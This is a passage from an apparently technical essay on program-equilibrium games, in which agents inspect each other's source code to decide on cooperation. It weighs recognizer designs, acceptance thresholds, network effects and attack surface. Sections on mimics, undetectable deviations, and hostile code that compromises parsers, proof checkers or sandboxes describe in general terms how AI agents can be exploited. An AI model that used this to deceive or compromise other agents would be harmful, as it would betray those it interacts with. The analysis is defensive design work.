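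In the gain formula, a refusal to disclose lowers h, the chance of mutual acceptance. In the worked example, h was 0.9 and the break-even value was 0.45. If only 60% of those counterparts let the agent read their code, h would fall to 0.54 and the gain would fall from 0.09 to 0.018. If fewer than half did, the developer would do better to leave out the recognizer, however efficient and accurate it was on the programs it could read, unless skipping the refused inspections also lowered its other costs.

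## Exploitation and attack surface

An agent that reads its counterpart's code takes in text that someone else wrote, possibly to make the agent misbehave. In a false acceptance, the recognizer runs as written but accepts a counterpart that then defects. In a compromise, hostile code triggers a fault in the recognizer, and the agent does something its developer never intended.

A false acceptance loses the agent at most P − S, or one unit per game, but the loss from a compromise, L, has no such limit. The agent may hold money, passwords or access to other systems, and an attacker who controls the agent can use them all. The two harms also need different remedies. A developer can reduce false acceptances with a stricter test, but that test may need more code, which gives an attacker more places to look for a fault.

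### When to accept a counterpart

Suppose a counterpart has passed the recognizer's test. Let *g* be the probability that it is genuine, meaning it cooperates if the agent accepts it and defects otherwise. If it isn't genuine, it is a mimic and defects either way.

```
average payoff from accepting = g·R + (1 − g)·S
payoff from rejecting         = P
accept if g > (P − S)/(R − S)
```

With the usual payoffs, the agent should accept if *g* is above 1/3. T doesn't appear in the rule because neither a genuine counterpart nor a mimic cooperates with an agent that defects.

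The rule becomes much stricter when being defected on is costly:

| S | Smallest *g* at which accepting breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 (33%) |
| −1 | 1/2 (50%) |
| −10 | 11/13 (85%) |
| −100 | 101/103 (98%) |

In the worked example with a gain of 0.09, 9% of all counterparts are genuine and pass the test, and 1% are mimics and pass it. That makes *g* 0.9, so the agent should accept even if S is −10. But at that S the developer shouldn't have added the recognizer, because losses to mimics would be 11 × 0.01 = 0.11 per encounter instead of 0.01, and the gain would fall to −0.01. The two decisions differ because the developer decides before the agent inspects anyone or risks being compromised, while the agent applies the acceptance rule after it has done both.

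### Reeve's acceptance thresholds

A developer who can make a test stricter or looser also influences *g*. Biologists have studied the same problem in animals that must tell nestmates from intruders, mostly using a model that H. Kern Reeve published in 1989. As Liebert and Starks (2004) explain in *The action component of recognition systems*, the animal compares another's cues, such as its smell, with an internal template and accepts it if the difference is below a threshold. When the cues of nestmates and intruders overlap, no threshold avoids every error, and loosening it to turn away fewer nestmates admits more intruders.

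Reeve's model has several versions. The "guard" version suits a program game best, because a guard at a nest entrance can accept any number of arrivals, whereas an animal looking for a mate may have to settle for one. Ord, King and Young (2011), in *Contrasting Theory with the Empirical Data of Species Recognition*, reprint its fitness function. With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and leaving out terms that don't depend on the threshold *t*, it becomes:

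```
W(t) = I·(R − P)·G(t) − i·(P − S)·B(t)
```

Here *I* and *i* are the numbers of genuine counterparts and mimics that the agent meets, and G(t) and B(t) are the shares of each that it accepts. At the best threshold, loosening the test slightly would gain as much from genuine counterparts as it would lose to mimics. A counterpart at that threshold is therefore genuine with probability (P − S)/(R − S), as in the acceptance rule. The rule has to hold for these borderline counterparts. If a developer checks only the average across all accepted counterparts, a large group of obviously genuine ones can hide a smaller group that the agent should have rejected.

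To see how much the threshold moves, suppose a recognizer scores how far a counterpart's code differs from a known scheme. Genuine counterparts average 0.4 and mimics 0.6, as in Ord and colleagues' calculations. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Genuine counterparts per mimic | S | Best threshold | Genuine counterparts accepted | Mimics accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
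| 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 91% | 26% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.76 | Almost all | 95% |
| 1 | −10 | 0.41 | 56% | 3% |
| 100 | −10 | 0.65 | 99% | 67% |

When mimics are rare and a defection loses the agent one unit, the best test accepts nearly everyone. Honey bee guards appear to behave this way. Liebert and Starks describe a study in which nectar became more plentiful, bees from other colonies robbed the hive less, and the guards became more tolerant until they accepted every arriving bee. At the other extreme, moorhens that haven't started laying destroy any egg they find in their nest, since it can't be their own.

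The wider evidence that animals follow the model is mixed. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) found 45 papers that derived a hypothesis from the model, and 79.5% reported results that agreed with it. However, Reeve coauthored this review, and it covers only papers that cite him. Ord and colleagues analyzed 92 studies of how animals respond to other species and found no general predictor of when they discriminate, although they had expected it to matter whether the other species was common. This is less of a problem for developers than for biologists, because developers can calculate the threshold rather than rely on evolution to find it. But developers need estimates of *I* and *i*, and these change. Scharf and colleagues suggest that animals may update their thresholds after a run of bad encounters, and a developer with a log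 of past counterparts can do the same.

The model also assumes that mimics don't get better at mimicry. *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure* (Sheehan and Reeve, 2020) drops that assumption. In its game, a discriminator tries to choose a genuine target over a mimic, and all three can spend effort to influence the choice. If all three spend something, the probability of a correct choice is the target's gain from being recognized divided by the sum of that gain and the mimic's gain from deceiving. If the mimic has three times as much to gain as the target, the discriminator is right a quarter of the time.

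The discriminator's stake in the outcome doesn't affect this probability, because when the discriminator invests more, the target invests less by the same amount. This exact offset depends on the cost functions that Sheehan and Reeve chose, so the numbers probably don't carry over to program games, but the mechanism could. If recognizers improve, the developers of genuine programs have less reason to make those programs easy to identify, while mimics have more to gain as more agents accept a scheme.

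### Why sound proofs rule out false acceptance

A similarity test has to accept some mimics whenever their scores overlap with those of genuine programs. DUPOC and CIMCIC avoid this problem by testing what the counterpart will do to them. Their protection depends on the proof system being sound, meaning everything it proves is true.

For DUPOC, the argument takes one step. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the counterpart cooperates with it, so if the system is sound, the counterpart does. CIMCIC needs slightly more:

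1. CIMCIC cooperates only if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies the counterpart's.
2. If the system is sound, this implication is true.
3. CIMCIC is cooperating, so the counterpart cooperates too.

Neither argument depends on the counterpart's design, so *f*, the chance that a mimic passes, is zero however cleverly the mimic is written. A limited search doesn't weaken this guarantee, because DUPOC and CIMCIC defect if the search runs out. They may miss some cooperation, but they never end up with a payoff of 0. CUPOD cooperates when its search fails, so it lacks this protection.

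Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency, which means only that the system never proves a contradiction. For example, a DUPOC could search for proofs in PA plus the assumption that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, this system is consistent too, but it proves the false statement that PA is inconsistent. A counterpart could exploit this by searching for a contradiction in PA and cooperating only once it finds one. DUPOC's system proves that the counterpart will find one, so DUPOC cooperates. The counterpart actually searches forever, which counts as defection, and DUPOC earns 0.

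This can't happen with a counterpart that always finishes running, because PA can prove what such a program does by tracing its execution. If DUPOC's system contains PA, it can prove that the program does the opposite only if it is inconsistent. So against programs with a time limit, which include any that a real agent would wait for, the developer only needs to trust that the system is consistent.

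The developer also has to trust that the counterpart runs the code it disclosed. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setup. If a counterpart can show one program and run another, DUPOC's proof is correct for the program shown but doesn't apply to the one that runs.

Duclaux and colleagues study games where programs may receive only partial information about each other. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the counterpart but takes whichever action the player prefers. When both players can do this, the equilibria in which neither randomizes over programs have the same outcomes as the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection, so even a very good recognizer cannot sustain cooperation in these equilibria when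 neither player can verify the other's code.

### What a text match guarantees

Text comparison offers no general guarantee against exploitation. The one exception is CwC, which is never exploited because a program with the same text takes the same action when given the same input.

A recognizer that compares the counterpart with the stored text of another program establishes only which program the counterpart is. The developer has to work out before release whether that program cooperates with the agent. The answer can change with each update to the agent, because the update changes the text that the counterpart reads. A developer who adds an unrelated feature without repeating the check may release an agent that cooperates with a known program and gets no cooperation in return.

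Barasz and colleagues describe a program with a similar weakness, JustBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the counterpart cooperates with FairBot, their name for DUPOC. The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish that the counterpart cooperates with JustBot. A counterpart that compares program text can therefore exploit JustBot by cooperating only with FairBot's exact text. Barasz and colleagues prove that JustBot can't be exploited by any program in the class they study, whose members act only on what they can prove about behavior, because JustBot and FairBot behave identically.

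JustBot was not expected to appear in practice, but it seems easy to write by accident. A developer might keep a reference version of an agent, have the recognizer prove how counterparts treat that version, and then release a version with slightly different text.

Tests that examine only part of the text are weaker still. If a recognizer compared only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Howard suggested, a mimic could contain the approved subroutine and ignore its result. This is an undetectable deviation in Duclaux and colleagues' sense, because the mimic changes its action without changing the part that the recognizer checks. The string-matching entries in the tournaments had this weakness too. For such tests, *f* can be close to 1 once a mimic's author knows what the recognizer checks, which the author can read in a program game.

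Testing a counterpart on sample inputs leaves a similar gap because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, the counterpart can deviate on any input outside the test set. Tests therefore deter defection only if the counterpart can't distinguish them from the real encounter.

### Faults in the recognizer's code

All of these guarantees apply to the recognizer as a mathematical function, but the agent runs it as software, and hostile input can make software fail in ways that no acceptance threshold can correct. Scharf and colleagues mention a possible parallel in paper wasps. The model predicted that wasps would become stricter after a parasitic species invaded their nest, but they accepted more intruders and also rejected more nestmates, perhaps because the parasites were manipulating the hosts' recognition system.

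The code that a recognizer adds can fail in several places:

| Component | Tests that need it | Fault | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser, which turns code into a structure that other software can analyze | Proof search, simulation | Misreads or mishandles unusual code | Crash, wrong conclusion or compromise |
| Proof checker | Proof search | Accepts an invalid proof | False acceptance |
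| Sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted code | Simulation | Lets the code affect something outside | Compromise |
| Limits on time and memory | Proof search, simulation | Fail to stop a run | Missed deadline or crash |

Exact text matching is the most brittle way to recognize a scheme, but it is also the safest to run. It needs almost no safeguards, because the agent compares the characters with a stored text without interpreting them. Simulation executes the counterpart's code, so its safety depends heavily on the sandbox and the time limit. Tournament entries have tested both by modifying outside variables or stalling on purpose.

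A faulty proof checker is a particular problem for DUPOC because it can make the program exploitable even when the proof system is sound. Developers can limit this risk by separating proof search from proof checking. The search program can then be large and complicated, because the checker rejects any invalid proof it produces.

Duclaux and colleagues worked this way when they formalized their results in Lean. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but Lean's kernel, its small core program, checked every proof. Readers have to trust only the kernel, ten definitions that the researchers added, and an existing library of mathematical logic. A developer could try to divide a recognizer similarly and spend most of the testing effort on the checker.

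### How the risk adds up

Each recognizer adds code that an attacker can target. If an agent has ten recognizers that fail independently, each with a 0.001 chance of compromise per encounter, the chance that at least one is compromised is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 = 1 − 0.99004 = 0.00996
```

The combined risk is almost ten times the risk from one recognizer. With L at 50, the expected loss rises from 0.05 to about 0.50 per encounter. Running the least demanding tests first reduces the average inspection effort but doesn't lower the risk much, because an attacker can write code that fails the early tests and reaches the weakest recognizer.

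Recognizers rarely fail independently, however, because developers reuse libraries. Suppose that most of each recognizer's risk comes from a parser they all share. The parser has a 0.0008 chance of compromise and each recognizer's own code has a 0.0002 chance. Each recognizer, taken alone, still has a risk of about 0.001, but the total for ten is now:

```
1 − (1 − 0.0008)·(1 − 0.0002)^10 = 0.0028
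```

Sharing the parser reduces the total by almost three quarters. After the first recognizer that uses the parser, each additional one adds only about 0.0002. A developer who treats the recognizers as independent would therefore support too few schemes.

Shared code undermines any protection that relies on two tests failing independently. If a fifth of mimics pass each of two independent tests, and the agent requires both, only 4% of mimics get through. If both tests use the same faulty component and a mimic that passes one always passes the other, a fifth still get through. A flaw in a popular library also affects every agent that uses it, so a developer with a thousand agents could lose all of them to one fault.

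The risks in different encounters aren't independent, because a flaw stays in the code until someone repairs it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a recognizer contains a usable flaw, and that one counterpart in ten would attack it. The average risk per encounter is 0.1%. If encounters were independent, the chance of at least one compromise over 1,000 encounters would be about 63%, but here it is only about 1%. If the recognizer does contain the flaw, however, the agent suffers about 100 compromises over those encounters unless someone intervenes.

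This makes detection very valuable. Without repairs, the expected loss over those 1,000 encounters is 50 units, the same as with independent risks. If the developer notices the first compromise and fixes the flaw before the next encounter, the expected loss falls to about 0.5. A developer who can monitor and update an agent can therefore justify supporting more schemes than one who does neither after release.

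### Whether isolation makes extra recognizers safe

The developer could limit the harm from a compromised recognizer by isolating the recognizers. If each ran in a container without access to money, passwords or the network, and could report only "accept" or "reject", an attacker who took one over could only choose its answer.

The objection is largely right. Isolation turns most compromises into false acceptances, which cost one unit instead of 50. Suppose that it fails in 1% of compromises and that the attacker forces an acceptance in the rest. The expected loss per encounter is then:

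```
0.001 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50) = 0.0015
```

In the worked example, isolating a recognizer in a container would cut its expected loss from 0.05 to about 0.0015 per encounter. The gain from the recognizer would rise from 0.09 to about 0.14, and the break-even prior would fall from 0.05 to about 0.023. Ten independent recognizers would have a combined expected loss of about 0.015. The container also takes time to run, but for a single recognizer it would be worthwhile unless it lowered the agent's payoff by nearly 0.05 per encounter.

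Isolation can't remove the harm from a wrong answer within the game. That harm is small when S is 0, but if S were −50, a forced acceptance would lose the agent 51 units, about as much as the compromise that the container is meant to prevent.

For DUPOC and CIMCIC, the developer can reduce this remaining risk by having the isolated search return the proof itself, which a small checker outside the container then verifies. An attacker who controls the search can't force an acceptance without also defeating the checker. A simulation produces no comparable proof, so to check its result the agent would have to run the hostile code again, perhaps in a second container built from different software.

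The container is itself shared code. An attacker who compromises any recognizer inside it can try to break out, so each new recognizer gives attackers another way to reach the container. The 1% failure rate is also only an assumption. If the container failed half the time, the expected loss would be about 0.026, and isolation would remove only about half of the original risk.

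## When a narrow recognizer beats a broad one

A developer can support one popular scheme cheaply, or pay more to cooperate with several. Suppose a program doesn't yet cooperate with schemes A, B or C. Supporting A alone costs 0.02 per encounter and supporting all three costs 0.20, counting everything that the gain formula subtracts. Mutual acceptance is certain, so the program earns R − P = 2 more from each counterpart it newly cooperates with. The better choice then depends on how common the schemes are:

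| Share using A | Share using B | Share using C | Gain from A alone | Gain from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.40 |

Adding B and C lowers the payoff by another 0.18 before any gains from cooperation, so it is worthwhile if their combined share is above 0.09. The broad program is at most 0.18 worse than the narrow one, while the narrow program can lose much more by missing a popular scheme, so uncertainty about the shares favors breadth. For example, if the combined share of B and C could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20, the largest possible regret is 0.18 for the broad program and 0.22 for the narrow one.

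This reasoning fails if A-type counterparts cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Suppose A, B and C have shares of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, and A is a version of CwC. A narrow program that copies A exactly still gains 0.98. The broad program contains extra code, so every A-type counterpart defects against it. It cooperates only with the 30% that use B or C, and gains 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. This assumes that it defects against A-type counterparts in return. If its recognizer still accepted them, it would lose another 0.50 and end at −0.10.

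### How counterparts respond to the added code

These counterparts reject the broad program because they read its recognizers too. Let *x* be the share of A-type counterparts that would cooperate with the narrow program but reject the broad one. With the same shares as before, the broad program gains 1.40 − *x*, so it is the better choice while *x* is below 0.42.

Some counterparts reject the broad program because they compare text. Others may fail to prove that it cooperates. Filan argued that in a world of proof-based programs, a program should be easy for others to prove things about, and that complexity makes this harder. (He added that it depends on how nice the other programs are.) But some kinds of complexity do more harm than others. Compare two programs with the same two tests:

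```
Program 1:  if test 1 passes: return C
            if test 2 passes: return C
            return D

Program 2:  if test 1 passes: return D
            if test 2 passes: return C
            return D
```

Suppose a DUPOC passes test 2 but not test 1. To prove that Program 1 cooperates, the DUPOC only needs to prove that test 2 passes and that test 1 eventually finishes, since passing test 1 would also lead to cooperation. For Program 2, it must also prove that test 1 fails. If test 1 is a proof search, this kind of statement causes trouble for PrudentBot. A recognizer that can only add cooperation therefore harms a program's legibility less than a check that can trigger defection. It still makes the program longer, and a counterpart with a small proof budget may be unable to prove what the program will do.

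A developer could also broaden DUPOC without adding a branch, by having it search for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA, which would let it prove everything it could before and more. But as Filan noted, other agents have difficulty proving things about a program whose proof system is too strong. A standard PrudentBot, for instance, would stop cooperating with this DUPOC.

Some counterparts reject a program because of whom else it accepts. Suppose a developer makes DUPOC more generous by letting it cooperate whenever its proof search runs out. The search also runs out against DefectBot, so DUPOC now cooperates with DefectBot, and PrudentBot rejects it for doing so. A clash between θ and ε has the same cause. Accepting more programs can also help a program gain acceptance, since some programs cooperate only with those that don't exploit unconditional cooperators. In a one-shot game, a counterpart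 loses two units by rejecting a willing cooperator, so a developer would have little reason to write such a rule except to catch exploitable programs or to influence other developers.

All of this depends on counterparts being able to see the added code. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial information, a rule called a transparency map determines what each program learns about its counterpart. A program might learn only which family of AI models its counterpart belongs to. If the narrow and broad programs look the same under this rule, every counterpart treats them alike, and the broad program again does better, by 1.40 to 0.98. However, a counterpart that can't see a recognizer may also be unable to verify that the program will cooperate.

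### Whether one short test can be broad

A developer might reply that a broad agent doesn't need a long list of recognizers. Oesterheld showed that DUPOC and the ε-grounded Fair Bot, each only a few lines of pseudo-code, cooperate with each other and with CIMCIC.

The reply is right about counterparts that examine behavior. If A, B and C were all schemes that examine behavior, one behavioral test with a total cost of *c* would gain 1.60 − *c* at the same shares. This beats three separate recognizers if *c* is below 0.20, and supporting A alone if *c* is below 0.62.

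But a few lines of pseudo-code can stand for a large program. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that a program like CIMCIC has to include a whole proof search system. To prove something about CIMCIC, a counterpart must first establish that this system works as intended, which is probably easier if many developers use the same one. The ε-grounded Fair Bot needs no proof searcher, but it needs a safe place to run other people's code. *c* has to include all of these requirements.

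Brevity also doesn't help against a program like CwC that requires an exact copy, because one extra space breaks the match just as a thousand extra lines would. If A is a version of CwC, the behavioral test gains at most 0.60 − *c*, which is less than the narrow program's 0.98 even if *c* is zero.

### Breadth as a similarity threshold

A program could tolerate some difference instead of requiring an exact match. When Filan asked what makes a program robust, Oesterheld said that a small, harmless change shouldn't destroy cooperation, but that it is less clear which changes are harmless. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) simplifies this question by replacing the counterpart's code with a single number.

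Each program sees only a measure of how different the two programs are, and cooperates if that measure is no higher than a threshold its developer chose. A mediator could supply the measure, or the agents might be able to tell that they come from the same code base. A program with a higher threshold is broader.

In the main example, the programs differ only in their thresholds. Each receives the gap between the two thresholds plus its own random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25. The first program cooperates when its noise is at most 0.25, which happens 25% of the time, and the second when its noise is at most 0.5, which happens 50% of the time.

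The next table shows what an agent earns against a counterpart with a threshold of 1, using the usual payoffs:

| Agent's threshold | Agent cooperates | Counterpart cooperates | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 50% | 1.5 |

Lowering the threshold lets the agent defect more often, but the counterpart then sees a larger difference and defects more too. Raising it above the counterpart's also makes the counterpart cooperate less, without benefiting the agent. Oesterheld and his coauthors prove that in this model the agent never has a reason to choose a higher threshold than the counterpart's, whatever the noise.

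A broad recognizer is therefore valuable only if the counterpart's is equally broad. With these payoffs, any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium, and so is mutual defection. Two programs with thresholds of 0.3 cooperate 30% of the time and earn 1.6 each. An agent with a threshold of 1 would earn only 0.7 against one of them.

A developer who doesn't know the counterpart's threshold might try a compromise. Suppose half of all counterparts use 1 and half use 0.3:

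| Agent's threshold | Payoff against 1 | Payoff against 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| 0.65 | 2.65 | 0.70 | 1.675 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 1.85 |

The midpoint does worse than matching either group. Matching the narrow group is better than matching the broad one unless the broad group makes up more than 45% of counterparts.

The measure has to count a difference in breadth as a difference between two programs, even though a threshold could be a tiny part of a real program, because ignoring thresholds would encourage exploitation. Suppose the measure gave the gap between thresholds a weight of *w*. An agent that lowered its threshold from 1 to 1 − *d* would defect (1 + *w*)*d* more often, for small *d*, and its counterpart would defect *wd* more often. The agent's payoff would change by (1 + *w*)*d* − 3*wd* = (1 − 2*w*)*d*, so it would profit from being slightly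 narrower whenever *w* is below one half. To deter this, the measure has to give thresholds a large weight, which also penalizes a program for being too broad.

Oesterheld and his coauthors also consider players who can sometimes make the measured difference appear to be zero. If this works with probability *m*, a program that always defects earns 1 + 3*m* against a counterpart with a threshold of 1. Defecting is profitable if *m* is above 2/3, which is also the limit on ε for the ε-grounded Fair Bot, because in both cases the counterpart cooperates with a defector with a fixed probability.

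Multiplying all the noise by a constant doesn't change which payoffs are possible, because developers can multiply their thresholds by the same constant. But if the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation isn't an equilibrium, because only programs that cooperate unconditionally could achieve it.

Their general results show that, with a suitable measure, a single similarity score can sustain the same range of outcomes that Tennenholtz found for programs that read each other's full code. Under some additional conditions on the game and the measure, the best equilibrium also gives both players the same payoff. The most important conditions are that the measure treats both players alike and rates no program as more similar to a given program than an exact copy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then cooperate equally often, which rules out outcomes where one always cooperates and the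 other does so only 60% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. Two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. The 26 runs without preparation generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network was first trained to do well against both a copy of itself and a randomly generated opponent. Of these 28 runs, 26 ended in a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77.

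The prepared networks cooperated almost fully at first, then partly unlearned cooperation. The researchers also warn that this preparation can produce networks that cooperate with opponents too different from themselves, because it is easier to tell a copy from a random program than from a trained defector. A developer who trains an agent to tolerate differences should therefore also test it against skilled defectors.

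### Broadening a program without changing its default

Broadening a program in any of these ways can make it lose some existing cooperation. The renegotiating programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues can avoid this loss under certain conditions, because they act as the original programs would unless both sides agree to the same improvement.

In their example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting, both people get 0 if the assistants choose different slots.

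| Slot both assistants choose | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each person expects the other's assistant to insist on its own favorite slot but give way to a program that never yields. Each person therefore submits a program that never yields. One assistant chooses slot 1 and the other chooses slot 2, so both people get 0. If both programs could renegotiate any mismatch to slot 3, each person would get 1.

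The guarantee that adding renegotiation never lowers a player's expected payoff depends on the player being certain that nobody will punish it. In full, this condition has two parts, which apply whenever the two programs fail to renegotiate:

1. The counterpart responds to the extended program exactly as it would to the default.
2. If the counterpart can also renegotiate, the player's own default responds to it as it would to the counterpart's default.

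To conclude that players will add renegotiation, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players choose it when they expect the same payoff with or without it.

The programs still have to agree on which improvement to make. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the counterpart's program. A shared rule then picks an efficient outcome from those both accept. Under somewhat stronger conditions, players never do worse by using programs that guarantee them the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so each person is guaranteed a payoff of at least 1.

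One of the stronger conditions is that a player is certain its counterpart won't withdraw any outcomes it already accepts when the player adds the outcomes needed for the guarantee. This is plausible because those added outcomes don't give the counterpart a reason to bargain harder, though a more generous offer might. Suppose both assistants accept slots 1 and 3, so they meet in slot 1, which is worth 3 to person 1. If person 1's assistant also offers slot 2, person 2 would do better with an assistant that refuses slot 1 when the other assistant offers slot 2. They would then meet in slot 2, which is worth only 1 to person 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore don't expect players to offer everything they would accept as a last resort.

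If the no-punishment condition doesn't hold, adding renegotiation can help or hurt the developer. Suppose that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gains cooperation from a share *r* of counterparts and loses it from a share *y* that reject the changed program. The average gain is 2(*r* − *y*), before subtracting any penalty for the extra code. If half of all counterparts cooperate only with an exact copy of the default program, *y* is at least one half and *r* is at most one half, so the developer can't gain on average even if renegotiation succeeds with everyone else.

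The model also assumes that programs can read each other's code exactly and check whether it follows the renegotiation template, so developers still have to agree on a template. They also need the same rule for choosing among acceptable outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players have no reason to prefer one such rule over another, and compare agreeing on a rule to agreeing on a programming language. Agreeing on a rule is easier than agreeing on who gets the better slot, but two developers who never communicate could still choose different rules.

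### Which conditions favor each choice

A developer can compare a broad program with a narrow one by counting the counterparts that each would gain or lose:

```
broad gain − narrow gain = (R − P)·(p_new − p_lost) − extra cost
```

Here p_new is the share of counterparts that cooperate only with the broad program, and p_lost is the share that cooperate only with the narrow one. In the example with exact copies, the formula gives 2 × (0.30 − 0.50) − 0.18 = −0.58. The formula assumes that the broad program defects against the counterparts it loses.

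| | Favors a narrow program | Favors a broad program |
|---|---|---|
| **Counterparts' schemes** | One scheme dominates | Several are common, or their shares are uncertain |
| **How counterparts decide** | Exact text, or proofs with small budgets | Behavior, with ample budgets |
| **What the added code does** | Looks for reasons to defect | Only adds cooperation |
| **Similarity thresholds** | Most counterparts have low ones | Most counterparts have high ones |
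| **Cost of a compromise** | High | Low, or the developer can isolate the recognizers |

A developer can measure p_lost before release by running both versions against published programs and any counterparts in the agent's log. If a counterpart cooperates with the narrow version but not the broad one, the developer can check whether reordering the tests or simplifying a branch would restore cooperation. No such change will help if the counterpart cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

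## How the choice changes what other developers adopt

Other developers also choose which schemes to support, and a scheme becomes more profitable to use as more programs accept it. The comparison of broad and narrow programs leaves this out because it holds the counterparts' designs fixed. A model with two competing schemes shows where these choices can lead.

### Two schemes and a program that supports both

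Suppose that every program supports scheme A, scheme B or both. Two programs cooperate if they have a scheme in common and defect otherwise. Cooperation earns each developer G = R − P more than mutual defection. Supporting a second scheme lowers a program's payoff by *k* in every encounter. If s_A is the share of programs that support only A, and s_B the share that support only B, the average payoffs are:

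```
A-only:  P + G·(1 − s_B)
B-only:  P + G·(1 − s_A)
dual:    P + G − k
```

A dual program earns more than an A-only program if s_B, the share of programs that support only B, is above k/G. If G is 2 and k is 0.09, the total subtracted in the worked example, dual support is worthwhile for A's developers as long as s_B is above 4.5%.

Suppose developers gradually replace programs that earn less with programs that earn more. The usual equation, replicator dynamics, makes each type's share grow at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. The next table shows what each type earns in five populations or, where a type is absent, what the first program of that type would earn.

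| A-only share | B-only share | Dual share | A-only earns | B-only earns | Dual earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.40 | 2.00 | 2.91 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.91 |
| 4.5% | 4.5% | 91% | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| 5.5% | 3.5% | 91% | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.91 |
| 60% | 1% | 39% | 2.98 | 1.80 | 2.91 |

When both types of single-scheme program are common, programs that recognize both schemes earn the most and spread. But once every program recognizes both, a developer can drop either scheme without losing any cooperation and save 0.09 per encounter, so single-scheme programs begin to spread.

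In the third row, all three types earn the same, so no developer has a reason to change. This balance is unstable. An A-only program earns G·(s_A − s_B) more than a B-only program, so the more common of the two always spreads faster. In the fourth row, a lead of two percentage points is enough to make A-only the best type and B-only the worst. A-only programs then spread until they make up the whole population. In an all-A population, a newcomer loses 0.09 per encounter by supporting both schemes and 2 by supporting only B.

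One scheme therefore takes over unless A-only and B-only programs start out equally common. Dual support delays this because it narrows the gap between their payoffs, from 0.40 in the first row to 0.04 in the fourth.

### Why the better scheme can lose

In this model, a better scheme can lose if too few programs use it at the start. Suppose B's test takes less computation, so that B-only programs earn an extra 0.05 per encounter. If there are no dual programs and B starts with 45% of programs, B-only programs earn 1.95 and A-only programs earn 2.10, so A takes over. B would need to start with more than 48.75% to win.

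Dual programs give B a better chance because they make popularity matter less. With 91% dual programs, 5.5% A-only and 3.5% B-only, the extra 0.05 raises B-only's payoff to 2.94, just above A-only's 2.93, so B gains on A despite starting with a smaller share.

A scheme can also lose its lead if only its own developers add support for the rival scheme. Suppose 60% of programs support only A and 40% support only B. Nearly all of A's developers then add support for B, leaving 2% A-only and 58% dual. B-only programs now earn 2.96, more than the dual programs' 2.91 and far more than the 2.20 that the remaining A-only programs earn. B's developers have almost no A-only programs left to accommodate, so they avoid the overhead of a second recognizer, and B replaces A as the leading scheme.

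### What a large developer can do

Most developers are too small to influence these shares, but some may run a large fraction of all agents. Suppose one developer runs 40% of all agents, and the rest are split between agents that support only A (40% of the population) and agents that support only B (20%).

| The large developer supports | It earns | Other A-only programs earn | B-only programs earn |
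|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 2.60 | 2.60 | 1.40 |
| B only | 2.20 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Both | 2.91 | 2.60 | 2.20 |

By supporting B as well as A, the large developer raises its own payoff by 0.31 and every B-only program's by 0.80. This can keep B in use, because B is needed until all its developers support A, and they now have less reason to. A B-only developer who adds support for A gains 1.51 per encounter if the large developer refuses to support B, but only 0.71 if it supports both. If adding the recognizer takes work worth 900 units, the developer gains back that much after about 600 encounters in the first case and about 1,270 in the second. A developer whose agent has 1,000 encounters left will therefore add support for A only if the large developer refuses to support B.

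Refusing can be profitable. The large developer earns 2.60 while B-only programs remain and 3 afterwards, compared with a steady 2.91 if it supports both and B survives. Refusal is better if the transition takes up less than this fraction of its encounters:

```
k / (G·s_B) = 0.09 / 0.40 = 0.225
```

A small developer can't gain this way. If it runs 1% of all agents, its refusal lowers a B-only program's payoff by only 0.02, which is unlikely to change anyone's plans, and the developer gives up 0.31 per encounter for nothing. Katz and Shapiro reached a similar conclusion about firms in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). Firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would increase overall welfare, and firms with small networks tend to favor it.

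The large developer's calculation also leaves out the effect of its refusal on B-only programs, each of which earns 0.80 less during the transition than it would have with the large developer's support. The large developer prefers A to B because A already has more users, and it would earn more with A alone even if B were better by up to 0.40 per encounter.

### Converters and stranded standards

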